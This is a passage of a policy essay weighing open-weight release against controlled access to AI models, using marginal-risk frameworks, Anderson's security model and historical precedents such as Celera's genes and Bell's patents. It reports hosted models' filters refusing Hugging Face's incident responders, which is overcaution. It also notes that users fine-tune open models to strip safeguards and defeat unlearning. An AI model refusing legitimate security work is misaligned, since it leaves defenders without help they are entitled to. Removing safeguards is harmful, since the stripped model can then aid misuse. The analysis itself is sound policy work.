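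They also cite Habibi, who found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier. If so, sales of other products may pay for many good open models but not for the most expensive ones, which the funding argument is mainly about.

Open release can also reduce other firms' investment, because a rich developer can use a free model to keep competitors out. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to its board that OpenAI publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. Willison (2026) quotes an email from the Musk v. Altman lawsuit in which Altman wrote that this would discourage rivals from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

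### What customers give up

A business that builds on a hosted model is exposed to price rises, new terms, retired versions and government orders like the one against Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that Anthropic's objections to that order resembled the open-weights letter it later declined to sign. Longer notice periods and a second provider would reduce the risk, but a contract can't override a government order, and a product tuned to one model may work badly on another.

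Providers also refuse legitimate users. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs. They had to submit large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. Hugging Face distributes open models, so this account serves its interests, and Fortune (2026) notes that it did not name the American model that failed. Still, filters in general have the problem it describes.

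Brockman advises companies to apply for OpenAI's vetted programme and practise with its tools before an attack. This would help large firms with security teams more than a small firm that is unprepared when it discovers a break-in. Early access also doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality, since Hugging Face wanted to keep stolen credentials and attackers' data on its own systems. OpenAI's customers have made similar requests. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, listed "full data control" among the reasons for publishing a new open model, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

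A provider may also compete with its customers. It can see from its records which products attract heavy use, and it can build a similar product without paying the API prices it charges everyone else. A contract can forbid this use of customers' data, but a small firm would struggle to prove where the idea for a rival product came from.

The broadest objection is that controlled access gives AI companies too much power. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Against the broader objection, Shevlane argues that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Wider access also doesn't always help people with less power. For example, an employee can't simply start using an AI surveillance system to monitor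 their boss.

Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies help decide who gets access, perhaps through a shared hub that hosts many developers' models under common rules. This would take some power from the developers, but customers would depend on the judgement of whoever ran the hub.

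## The case that the answer depends on the model and the alternatives

A third camp thinks that whether open release or controlled access is better depends on how much benefit or harm a particular release adds to what people can already do with hosted models, older open-weight models, search engines and ordinary software. The answer can differ between two models released on the same day, and it can change for one model within months as rivals catch up or defences improve.

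Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of fraud, and 900 already have a tool that works. A new open-weight model that works equally well enables only the other 100. Benefits can be counted the same way. If developers build 1,000 useful products on the model, and 900 would have worked just as well through an API, only 100 are due to open release.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the added harm from open release "marginal risk" and proposes six steps for estimating it. Most of the paper's 25 authors work at universities, but some work at organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

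### Six steps for estimating what a release adds

The method adapts threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse: searching software for exploitable flaws, and making fake intimate images of real people.

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Fake intimate images |
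|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers working alone, in small groups or for states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
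| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting bugs, defenders' own searches | Large platforms take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Non-experts make vast numbers of images, with models fine-tuned to depict specific people |
| 5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is hardly feasible |
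| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to the best tools | Small or encrypted services remain out of reach |

A 2024 assessment concluded that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws and considerable risk in fake images. Nobody can withdraw the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how dangerous a release is. The low rating for software flaws depended on the balance between attack and defence staying roughly the same as models improved. Models have since become far better at hacking, so that rating is weak evidence of the risk from a release in 2026.

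Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. Each covered a different kind of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six of them. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

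Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. The six studies describe ways to do harm but don't establish that open models make the harm more common. The size of the marginal risk is therefore unknown, and it may not be small.

The framework also has gaps that its designers acknowledge. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also doesn't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst can't start step 1 for these, so the framework is least useful for the unforeseen harms that worry advocates of controlled access.

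### When openness helps attackers and defenders equally

Step 5 is difficult because a tool that helps attackers often helps defenders too. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied this problem for software in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Anyone can search open-source code for faults, whether to fix them or to exploit them. Anderson showed that, under certain conditions, this openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

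Suppose a program has many faults, and that a given fault shows up at an average rate of ε per hour of random testing. Testers fix each fault as soon as they find it, so this one survives t hours with probability e^(−εt). Some faults are far harder to find than others. In Anderson's model the number of faults with a rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε, which means that as many faults turn up every 10 to 100 hours as every 100 to 1,000. Adding up the failures that the surviving faults cause gives:

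Failure rate after t hours = ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, a program fails about once every 10,000 hours after 10,000 hours of testing.

Now suppose that the company keeps its code secret, which makes every fault λ times harder to find. Testers then get only t/λ hours' worth of work done in t hours. The faults they leave behind would give an attacker who had the code a success rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the code and works λ times more slowly, so the rate is:

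(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

This is the same as for open code. A later version, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ, the factor by which lacking the code slows testing, is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, 10,000 hours of testing without the code are equivalent to 2,000 hours with it. An attacker would then need about 2,000 hours to find a remaining fault with the code and 10,000 without it.

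The effects cancel only if secrecy slows both sides equally. If a company's staff test with the code and attackers work without it, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt). Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers do far more testing than a few dozen staff. A closed AI lab may keep more of the advantage, since its staff can study the weights and outsiders can't, but only if the lab does a large share of the testing itself.

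Anderson's formula also applies when people use an AI model to find faults in other software. Suppose a program has had 10,000 hours of testing when someone publishes a model that makes everybody five times faster at finding faults. The earlier testing is now equivalent to only 2,000 hours with the model, so the attackers' success rate rises fivefold, from K/10,000 to K/2,000. Defenders need 8,000 more hours of testing with the model to bring the rate back down. If they get the model first and finish this work before attackers have it, attackers never get the higher success rate. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's policy of giving trusted defenders a head start.

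Defenders are often slow to fix the flaws they find. Anderson wrote that most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had patches. Customers sometimes have good reason to wait, because a patch can stop a critical system from working. Vendors delay too. Anderson's team once told a vendor about a flaw nine months before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

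Attackers can also concentrate their effort, while defenders have to protect everything. Suppose a system has a million faults, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one fault and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has a 0.1% chance of finding that particular fault, and so will almost certainly miss it.

Other departures from the model favour openness. Programmers may take more care when they know that others will read their code, which lowers K. Anderson noted that Windows and the open-source system Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. He inferred that Linux made up for having fewer users through better code or more effective testing.

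The result is least useful for harms that defenders can't fix quickly. A software company can fix a fault on every machine that installs its update, but a victim can't remove a fake image from every phone that has a copy, and developing a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer than updating software. In such cases defenders gain much less than attackers from having the same model. The symmetry argument therefore supports open release most strongly for software security, provided that defenders patch quickly, and hardly at all for biological weapons.

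### The US government's report of 2024

The US government adopted marginal risk as its test in July 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote one after collecting 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

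NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk or benefit of open weights as marginal only if it exceeds both what closed models bring and what other technologies, such as search engines, bring, and if it comes from future releases rather than from weights already in circulation.

Commenters generally supported the approach. They included Meta, Microsoft and the data company Databricks, which had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats.

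NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government collect evidence, measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. It called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult" and suggested watching the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, because open models would probably match them within months or years. Without that warning, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was public. The best open-weight models are now only months behind, so officials who wait for this warning have little time to act on it.

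### Objections to counting only what a release adds

Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 5% over the models already available. After 20 such releases, the risk could be about 2.7 times its starting level (1.05²⁰), even though every model passed. Bengio and colleagues warned of this in their 2025 report and argued that companies or regulators must first set the total risk they will tolerate.

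In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues object in particular to judging each open-weight release against the previous one. They call this a "slippery slope" because nobody can withdraw either release.

The objection is strong when marginal risk is used as a standing rule but weaker when it guides a single decision. A developer deciding today can't change what is already public, so withholding a model that adds no risk would deprive users of its benefits and protect nobody. A standing rule also has to account for how each decision affects later ones. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A regulator needs both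 comparisons, because the first shows how far total risk has risen and the second shows what one release would change.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an analyst might estimate the risk that language models add. The researchers break an attack into steps, use historical rates, incident reports and expert opinion to estimate the probability of each step when attackers don't use language models, and then estimate how much the models add. Any such comparison should state the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

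Another difficulty is that a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had safety policies that considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI said it would weaken its safeguards in response to a rival only if the overall risk of severe harm didn't rise meaningfully, and that it would still keep them stronger than the rival's.

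Misuse will stay level when a second company relaxes its safeguards only if wrongdoers already know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold. They add that accidents, such as bad medical advice, probably increase with the number of people who use a risky model.

Meta's 2025 policy put a model in its most dangerous category only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Read literally, this would keep two equally dangerous models released on the same day out of the category, because neither would be necessary for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator can say that precautions at that mine would have made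 no difference, but courts in some countries would still hold all of the operators liable.

Open-weight models have not yet caused a widely recognised catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe. If every release carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, 20 releases would still have a 36% chance of passing without one. Later models are also more capable, so the record of earlier ones is a poor guide to their safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes further and argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

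Özcan and colleagues would publish advanced models only with credible evidence that developers can control the risks. NTIA in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. When evidence is scarce, the outcome depends largely on who bears that burden, and marginal risk analysis can't determine who should.

### Releasing models by tier

Proposals for tiered release try to give developers a procedure for deciding how to release each model. The most detailed one from 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), comes partly from Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in rules that allow open release. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights with ordinary precautions. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow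 model, for instance by starting with vetted researchers or an API, and suspend the release of a red one.

The zone depends on what the model can do, who could misuse it, where people would run it and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues would assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, rather than the version the developer publishes. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have done this themselves. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

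The answer also depends on how the developer trained the model. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better because the model never learns it, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. Security partners tested GLM-5.3 first. Z.AI then widened access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists staged deployment among the areas that still need research.

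Tse and colleagues also match the amount of testing to the distance from the best closed models. A release that surpasses them gets the most scrutiny, and one well below them gets a light check. This keeps costs down for small developers, but it brings back the moving baseline, because increasingly capable open models can qualify for the light check as closed models improve. The approach also assumes that wrongdoers can already use a closed model's abilities, which is true only to the extent that the model's safeguards fail. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of total risk, which would help if someone had the authority to act on them.

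### Why incident counts are not comparable

All of these methods need evidence of how people misuse models. Hosted providers can search their logs for it, while the developer of a downloadable model normally sees nothing after the download. Casper and colleagues report that people download gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, but a download count doesn't show how many people run the model or what they do with it.

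Suppose that criminals misuse a hosted model and an open-weight model 1,000 times each. The hosted model's provider detects and reports 30% of its cases, while investigators trace 2% of the open-weight model's cases back to it. The public record would then contain 300 incidents for the hosted model and 20 for the open-weight one. If criminals had instead misused the open-weight model 5,000 times, the record would contain 100 incidents for it, and the hosted model would still look worse, with three times as many.

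The detection rates here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The real rates also change over time, so a rise in a provider's reported cases may reflect more misuse or better detection. A provider may publicise the accounts it has banned to show that it is vigilant, or keep quiet about a failure that would embarrass it.

Some evidence about misuse is easier to find for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers can count the modified models that people share publicly, whereas a successful jailbreak in a private chat may leave no public trace. But the number of modified models doesn't measure harm, because some people may download them for fiction or security research, and one popular model could do more harm than a thousand that nobody uses.

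People who build something useful with downloaded weights often publish it to win customers or credit, while criminals hide what they do. Counting known uses therefore tends to make open release look better than it is. For a hosted model, the count includes misuse that its provider has searched for and found, but may leave out many useful products whose makers never name the model.

Tse and colleagues suggest estimating hidden misuse from abuse of similar hosted models and from modified versions that people share publicly. Researchers can use these methods to learn what kinds of misuse occur, but not how often. Hosted models also attract different users, since criminals who fear monitoring have a reason to avoid them.

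Uplift studies are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without a model, so they avoid the problem of missing logs. They measure what the model makes possible, but not how many people will try it. Measuring actual harm, using data such as fraud losses or victim reports, covers open and controlled-access models equally, but the harm is hard to trace to a particular model. A bank may record that a customer lost money to a phishing email without knowing which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

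## Whether open access led to more follow-on innovation in earlier technologies

Economists have used records of follow-on work to measure what happened when an existing technology became easier or harder to use. Scientists cite the papers they build on, inventors cite earlier patents, and mining companies announce their discoveries. Such records are better than those for AI models, because nobody can count everything people do with downloaded copies of a model.

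Comparing open technologies with restricted ones would be misleading, because owners choose what to restrict. If companies mostly restrict their most valuable inventions, those may attract more follow-on work than open ones despite the restrictions. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a technology's value determines who can use it or when. They often calculate a "difference in differences". Suppose papers on restricted genes rise from 40 a year to 60 once the restrictions end, while papers on similar unrestricted genes rise from 50 to 60. General growth in research probably explains 10 of the 20 extra papers, so the estimated effect of opening access is the other 10 papers a year.

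### Genes that a company sequenced first

Sequencing a gene means working out the order of the chemical letters in a stretch of DNA. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its labs had to post their sequences online within 24 hours. The company Celera began its own sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft of the genome. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera therefore controlled access to some genes for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them too.

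Anyone could view Celera's data on these genes free of charge after agreeing not to sell or redistribute it, and academics could use it in non-commercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each lab. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence.

Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010) compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public Human Genome Project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

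Part of this gap existed before Celera imposed any terms. The public project had chosen to sequence some genes of known medical value first, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers scientists had already written about each gene, the gap in later papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, or about 15% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests was still about 23% of the average. Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced follow-on innovation by 20 to 30% overall.

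A cleaner comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene didn't predict the year it was re-sequenced. The rate of new papers on the two groups soon converged, but scientists still knew less about the traits linked to the genes that became free in 2003. Williams couldn't rule out that the extra year of restrictions had permanently set back research on those genes by a year.

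Williams suggests several reasons why Celera and a company with a profitable idea might not have agreed on a licence, even though in theory they should always have been able to. A company that negotiated first had to reveal its idea to Celera, which developed gene-based products itself and could copy it. A company that did the research first had already spent its money, so it had little bargaining power. Even academics who needed no licence worried about the terms, and one didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

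Williams's estimates have two limits. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than the comparison implies. Celera may also have sequenced the genome only because it expected to sell the data. After Celera began competing with it, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, so research on every gene may have started earlier. Williams concludes that society might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum and put its genes in the public domain. A government could in principle do the same with an AI model by buying the rights and releasing it openly.

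### Gene patents made little difference

A later study of genes reached a different conclusion. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to the exact genes they claimed, then measured later scientific research and commercial investment.

Sampat and Williams found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on innovation. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have made patents look better for innovation than they were. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones, and separately used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

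One possible explanation is that a patent application publishes the gene's sequence, so scientists can start work and deal with the patent later, or ignore it. People who wanted Celera's data had to accept its terms before seeing it. Surveys cited by Williams are consistent with this explanation, as they found that scientists chose different projects when they had trouble getting materials, data or software. If the explanation is right, a restrictive licence on published weights may discourage much less work than keeping the weights private.

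### Engineered mice

Scientists who study mice need the physical animals, so whoever controls the supply has considerable power over research. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held rights over some widely useful mice, including a type engineered to develop cancer. Late in the decade, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that made it cheaper and easier for academics to use them.

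Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared these mice with engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. They linked each mouse to a scientific paper and tracked the later research that built on it. According to Williams, an early draft reported a 20 to 40% increase in citations. Murray and colleagues attribute the increase to a substantial rise in the variety of research. New researchers also began using the mice. This is some of the best evidence that wider access brings in more people and more varied attempts, as the case for open release assumes.

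The agreements also didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which could have happened if tighter control had been rewarding the scientists who made them. But academics, who work largely for grants and reputation, created many of these mice. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model and recovers the money by selling access may react differently. The study also measures scientific papers, and a 30% rise in citations doesn't necessarily mean 30% more treatments.

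### Bell's patents and who used them

In 1956 an antitrust settlement required the Bell System, which ran most of the US telephone network, to license all its existing patents free of charge. It covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The settlement also barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications. The government had sued Bell in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment and wanted to break it up, but the Department of Defense lobbied against this.

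In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Their 2020 version compared Bell's patents with matched patents from other owners. Citations rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. The researchers estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

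Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by only about 6%. Large companies probably had less to gain because they could already negotiate licences, often by offering their own patents in exchange. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to "really get started".

However, innovation didn't increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the government was trying to open. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival could use Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell to. An AI start-up with a free model could be in the same position if the maker of the leading office software let only its own AI assistant work inside its programs.

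The Bell case also complicates the explanation for the gene patents, because Bell's inventions were already public too, and only permission to use them changed. Manufacturers may be more careful about patents than scientists are, because they sell their products openly and have enough money to be worth suing.

The increase in innovation after the settlement may overstate the effect of free licences, because the settlement also kept Bell out of the industries where the increase occurred. Newcomers knew they wouldn't have to compete with Bell, which could have encouraged them even if they had paid for the patents. And because the settlement covered inventions Bell had already made, it couldn't have reduced the effort that went into them. Bell did less follow-on work on its own patents afterwards, but the drop was smaller than the increase elsewhere. Bell was also a regulated monopoly whose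 permitted profits depended little on royalties, so an AI developer that expected to lose control of its next model would have a stronger reason than Bell had to cut spending.

Estimates from other studies vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite research in biotechnology and chemistry that found increases of 10 to 20% when patent restrictions ended. They also cite a study that found a 50% increase after courts struck down patents. Companies challenge a patent in court mainly when it blocks something they want to do, so the 50% figure probably overstates the effect of removing a typical patent.

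### Satellite maps and gold

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. Geologists can use the images to find faults and rock types associated with gold, which helps them decide where to drill. Technical failures and clouds left gaps in the early coverage, so some regions got usable images years before others. *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015) used these differences in timing to compare regions.

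In a later version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj reports that significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after the satellites had mapped a region, and that new entrants' share of them rose from about 10% to 25%. If a region had 100 discoveries without the images and 200 with them, entrants' discoveries would rise from 10 to 50 and established companies' from 90 to 150. Entrants would gain far more in proportion, but established companies would still make 60 of the 100 extra discoveries.

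Nagaraj also found larger gains in regions with strong local institutions. A map doesn't help much if the company that finds gold can't be confident of keeping the right to mine it.

This comparison is between having satellite images and not having them, so it doesn't show how many of the extra discoveries companies would have made if NASA had sold the images at a moderate price. That would be closer to the choice between publishing a model and offering an API. Some of the discoveries might also have happened later anyway. Cloudy regions may differ from clear ones in other ways, though this is less of a concern for gaps in coverage caused by technical failures.

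### Granting access and giving up control

The studies of genes, mice and patents mostly treat openness as a single scale. In his research on handheld computers, the forerunners of smartphones, Kevin Boudreau distinguishes two ways an owner can open a technology. The owner can grant access, which lets outsiders build products that work with the technology, or give up control of it, so that outsiders also help decide how it develops. Palm, for example, licensed its operating system to other device makers, including Sony, but continued to develop the system itself. Other companies shared ownership of their operating systems or let outsiders alter the code.

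In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), Boudreau studied 21 handheld systems between 1990 and 2004. Granting more access to independent hardware companies sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. When owners of operating systems also gave up control, the additional speedup was about a tenth as large.

This is probably the closest precedent for the choice between an API and published weights. Opening an API grants access, while publishing the weights also gives up control, at least over the copies people download. If AI followed the same pattern, most of the new products would come from making an internal model widely available through an API, and publishing the weights would add fewer.

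The comparison with AI models isn't exact, because a licensed device maker put a copy of the operating system on every device it sold, and the system's owner couldn't read what customers typed or switch off the devices. Access to a handheld system therefore gave outsiders some of the independence that people now get only from having a model's weights. Boudreau also counted new devices, which access would be expected to encourage. That count would miss new kinds of operating system, which are the equivalent of the different kinds of model that people can make from weights, such as a smaller model or one for a neglected language.

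The owners also chose their own policies, and there were only 21 systems. Owners may have given up control because their systems were failing, much as developers with weaker AI models have more reason to publish them. That would make giving up control look less useful than it was.

Boudreau's other work also suggests that owners have reasons to keep some control. *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, an earlier paper on the same industry, found that innovations affecting a whole system benefited from tight, integrated control. For example, a new kind of wireless connection might need simultaneous changes to the chips, the operating system and the applications, which is easier when one company can coordinate them. *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* found that the most successful owners mostly opened their systems to outside developers while still coordinating the whole.

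### Minitel and the Internet

People often illustrate the value of openness by comparing two networks, such as the Internet and France's Minitel. The French telephone authority launched Minitel nationally in 1982 and lent households a small terminal for free. People used it to look up telephone numbers, book train tickets and check their bank accounts about a decade before most people had heard of the Web. Minitel closed in 2012, long after the Internet had overtaken it.

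Minitel was partly open. France's telephone authority ran the network and the billing, but outside companies ran most of the services on their own computers. Users paid by the minute through their telephone bills, and the authority passed much of the money to the service's owner. By the mid-1990s there were more than 20,000 services, including some the authority had not planned for. In an early trial in Strasbourg, users turned a help function into a way to chat with one another, and chat, much of it erotic, became one of the network's most profitable uses.

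In Boudreau's terms, the telephone authority granted access but kept control. This worked well for services that suited the existing terminals and billing system, but less well for ideas that needed a different kind of network. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the physics laboratory CERN, could release the World Wide Web in 1991 without asking the Internet's operators, because any connected computer could run the software. A comparable change to Minitel would have needed the authority's agreement and probably millions of new terminals.

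Outsiders innovated on Minitel even though it was centrally run. On the Internet, the inventor of the Web created something enormously valuable without needing an operator's permission. But comparing the two networks can't show how much of the Internet's success was due to openness, because the Internet also had a larger market, years of public research funding and users with personal computers, which could store files and run new programs, unlike Minitel's basic terminals.

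The choice of such examples is also biased toward successes like the Internet. OSI, a rival family of open network standards, had the support of many governments in the 1980s but largely failed. Someone who compared OSI with Minitel in 1990 could have concluded that central control was better.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the difference between these results may come from what outsiders could already do before access widened.

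| Technology | Before the change | After the change | Closest change in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | Academics could use the data under contract; companies had to pay and negotiate | Anyone could use the data without conditions | From a hosted model with terms of use to published weights |
| Gene patents | Anyone could read the sequence, but some uses needed permission | The same, without the need for permission | From a restrictive licence on published weights to a permissive one |
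| Engineered mice | Academics needed the mice and had to accept DuPont's terms | Academics could get the mice on easier terms | Cheaper and less restricted access for researchers |
| Bell's patents | Anyone could read the designs, but Bell could refuse a licence | Anyone could use the designs free | From a restrictive licence to a permissive one |
| Landsat images | Nobody had satellite images of the region | Explorers could get them | From no model with a given ability to one that people can use |
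| Handheld systems | The owner's own engineers made the devices | Outsiders could make devices; some could also change the system | From an internal model to an API, and then to published weights |

The largest increases were a near doubling for gold and a rise of up to fivefold for handheld devices. Both followed changes that gave outsiders something they couldn't use before. Where outsiders already had the technology or could get it on some terms, the increase was usually between zero and 40%. These outcomes can't be compared exactly, since a citation is worth far less than a gold mine. Still, the precedents give little reason to expect that publishing the weights of a model already sold through an API would multiply the useful work built on it. They are more consistent with an increase of some tens of per cent.

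Even that may be too high for products that an API can support. Celera's customers had to negotiate with a company that might copy their ideas, whereas a programmer can usually open an API account in minutes and pay a published price. The provider can still see the requests and might build a rival product, but the programmer doesn't have to describe an invention to it before starting work. For uses that an API rules out, such as studying the model's internal workings or running it on a hospital's own computers, the right comparison is with a technology that its owner withholds altogether, and the effect of publishing could be much larger than 40%. The total effect depends on how many valuable uses an API rules out, which none of the historical studies can show.

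Running costs make these precedents harder to apply to AI. A published gene sequence costs almost nothing to read, and a free patent licence adds nothing to the cost of a factory, but people who download a large AI model still have to pay for chips or hosting. Start-ups, individuals and new entrants gained proportionally the most from Bell's patents and the satellite images, but their counterparts in AI are the least able to buy the hardware. They may gain more from small models that run on a laptop, or from cheap hosting from competing firms, than from the right to download the largest models.

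AI also changes much faster. A US patent lasted 17 years in Bell's time, and Celera's restrictions lasted up to two years. An open-weight model now often matches a closed one within months. If a restriction delays follow-on research for about as long as it lasts, as may have happened with Celera's genes, keeping one model closed now delays that research by months rather than years. But a few months can be most of an AI product's useful life. Researchers may also never return to a question about a particular model once its provider has retired it, whereas scientists could still study Celera's genes after 2003.

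## Whether open tools did more harm in earlier technologies

Harm is harder to measure than follow-on innovation because criminals don't cite the tools they use. The best records are court statistics, scans of the internet for attackers' servers, and investigations of particular attacks. Few have a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the studies of genes and patents. But they cover openly available, seller-restricted, and leaked tools, so they give some idea of what restricting access achieved.

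### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, which protects drug deals as well as bank transfers. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

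The government struggled to control anything that people could copy. In 1994 officials let an engineer export a textbook that contained complete encryption programs, but required a licence for the same programs on a disk. Companies were easier to control. Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computing time to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The rules therefore left ordinary foreign customers with weak protection, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download PGP.

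The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described a conflict between intelligence agencies that wanted to intercept messages and businesses that needed to protect them. It recommended that the government promote widespread use of encryption. According to Tech Monitor, the report also found that export controls were damaging the US information technology industry. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail products with strong encryption after a review.

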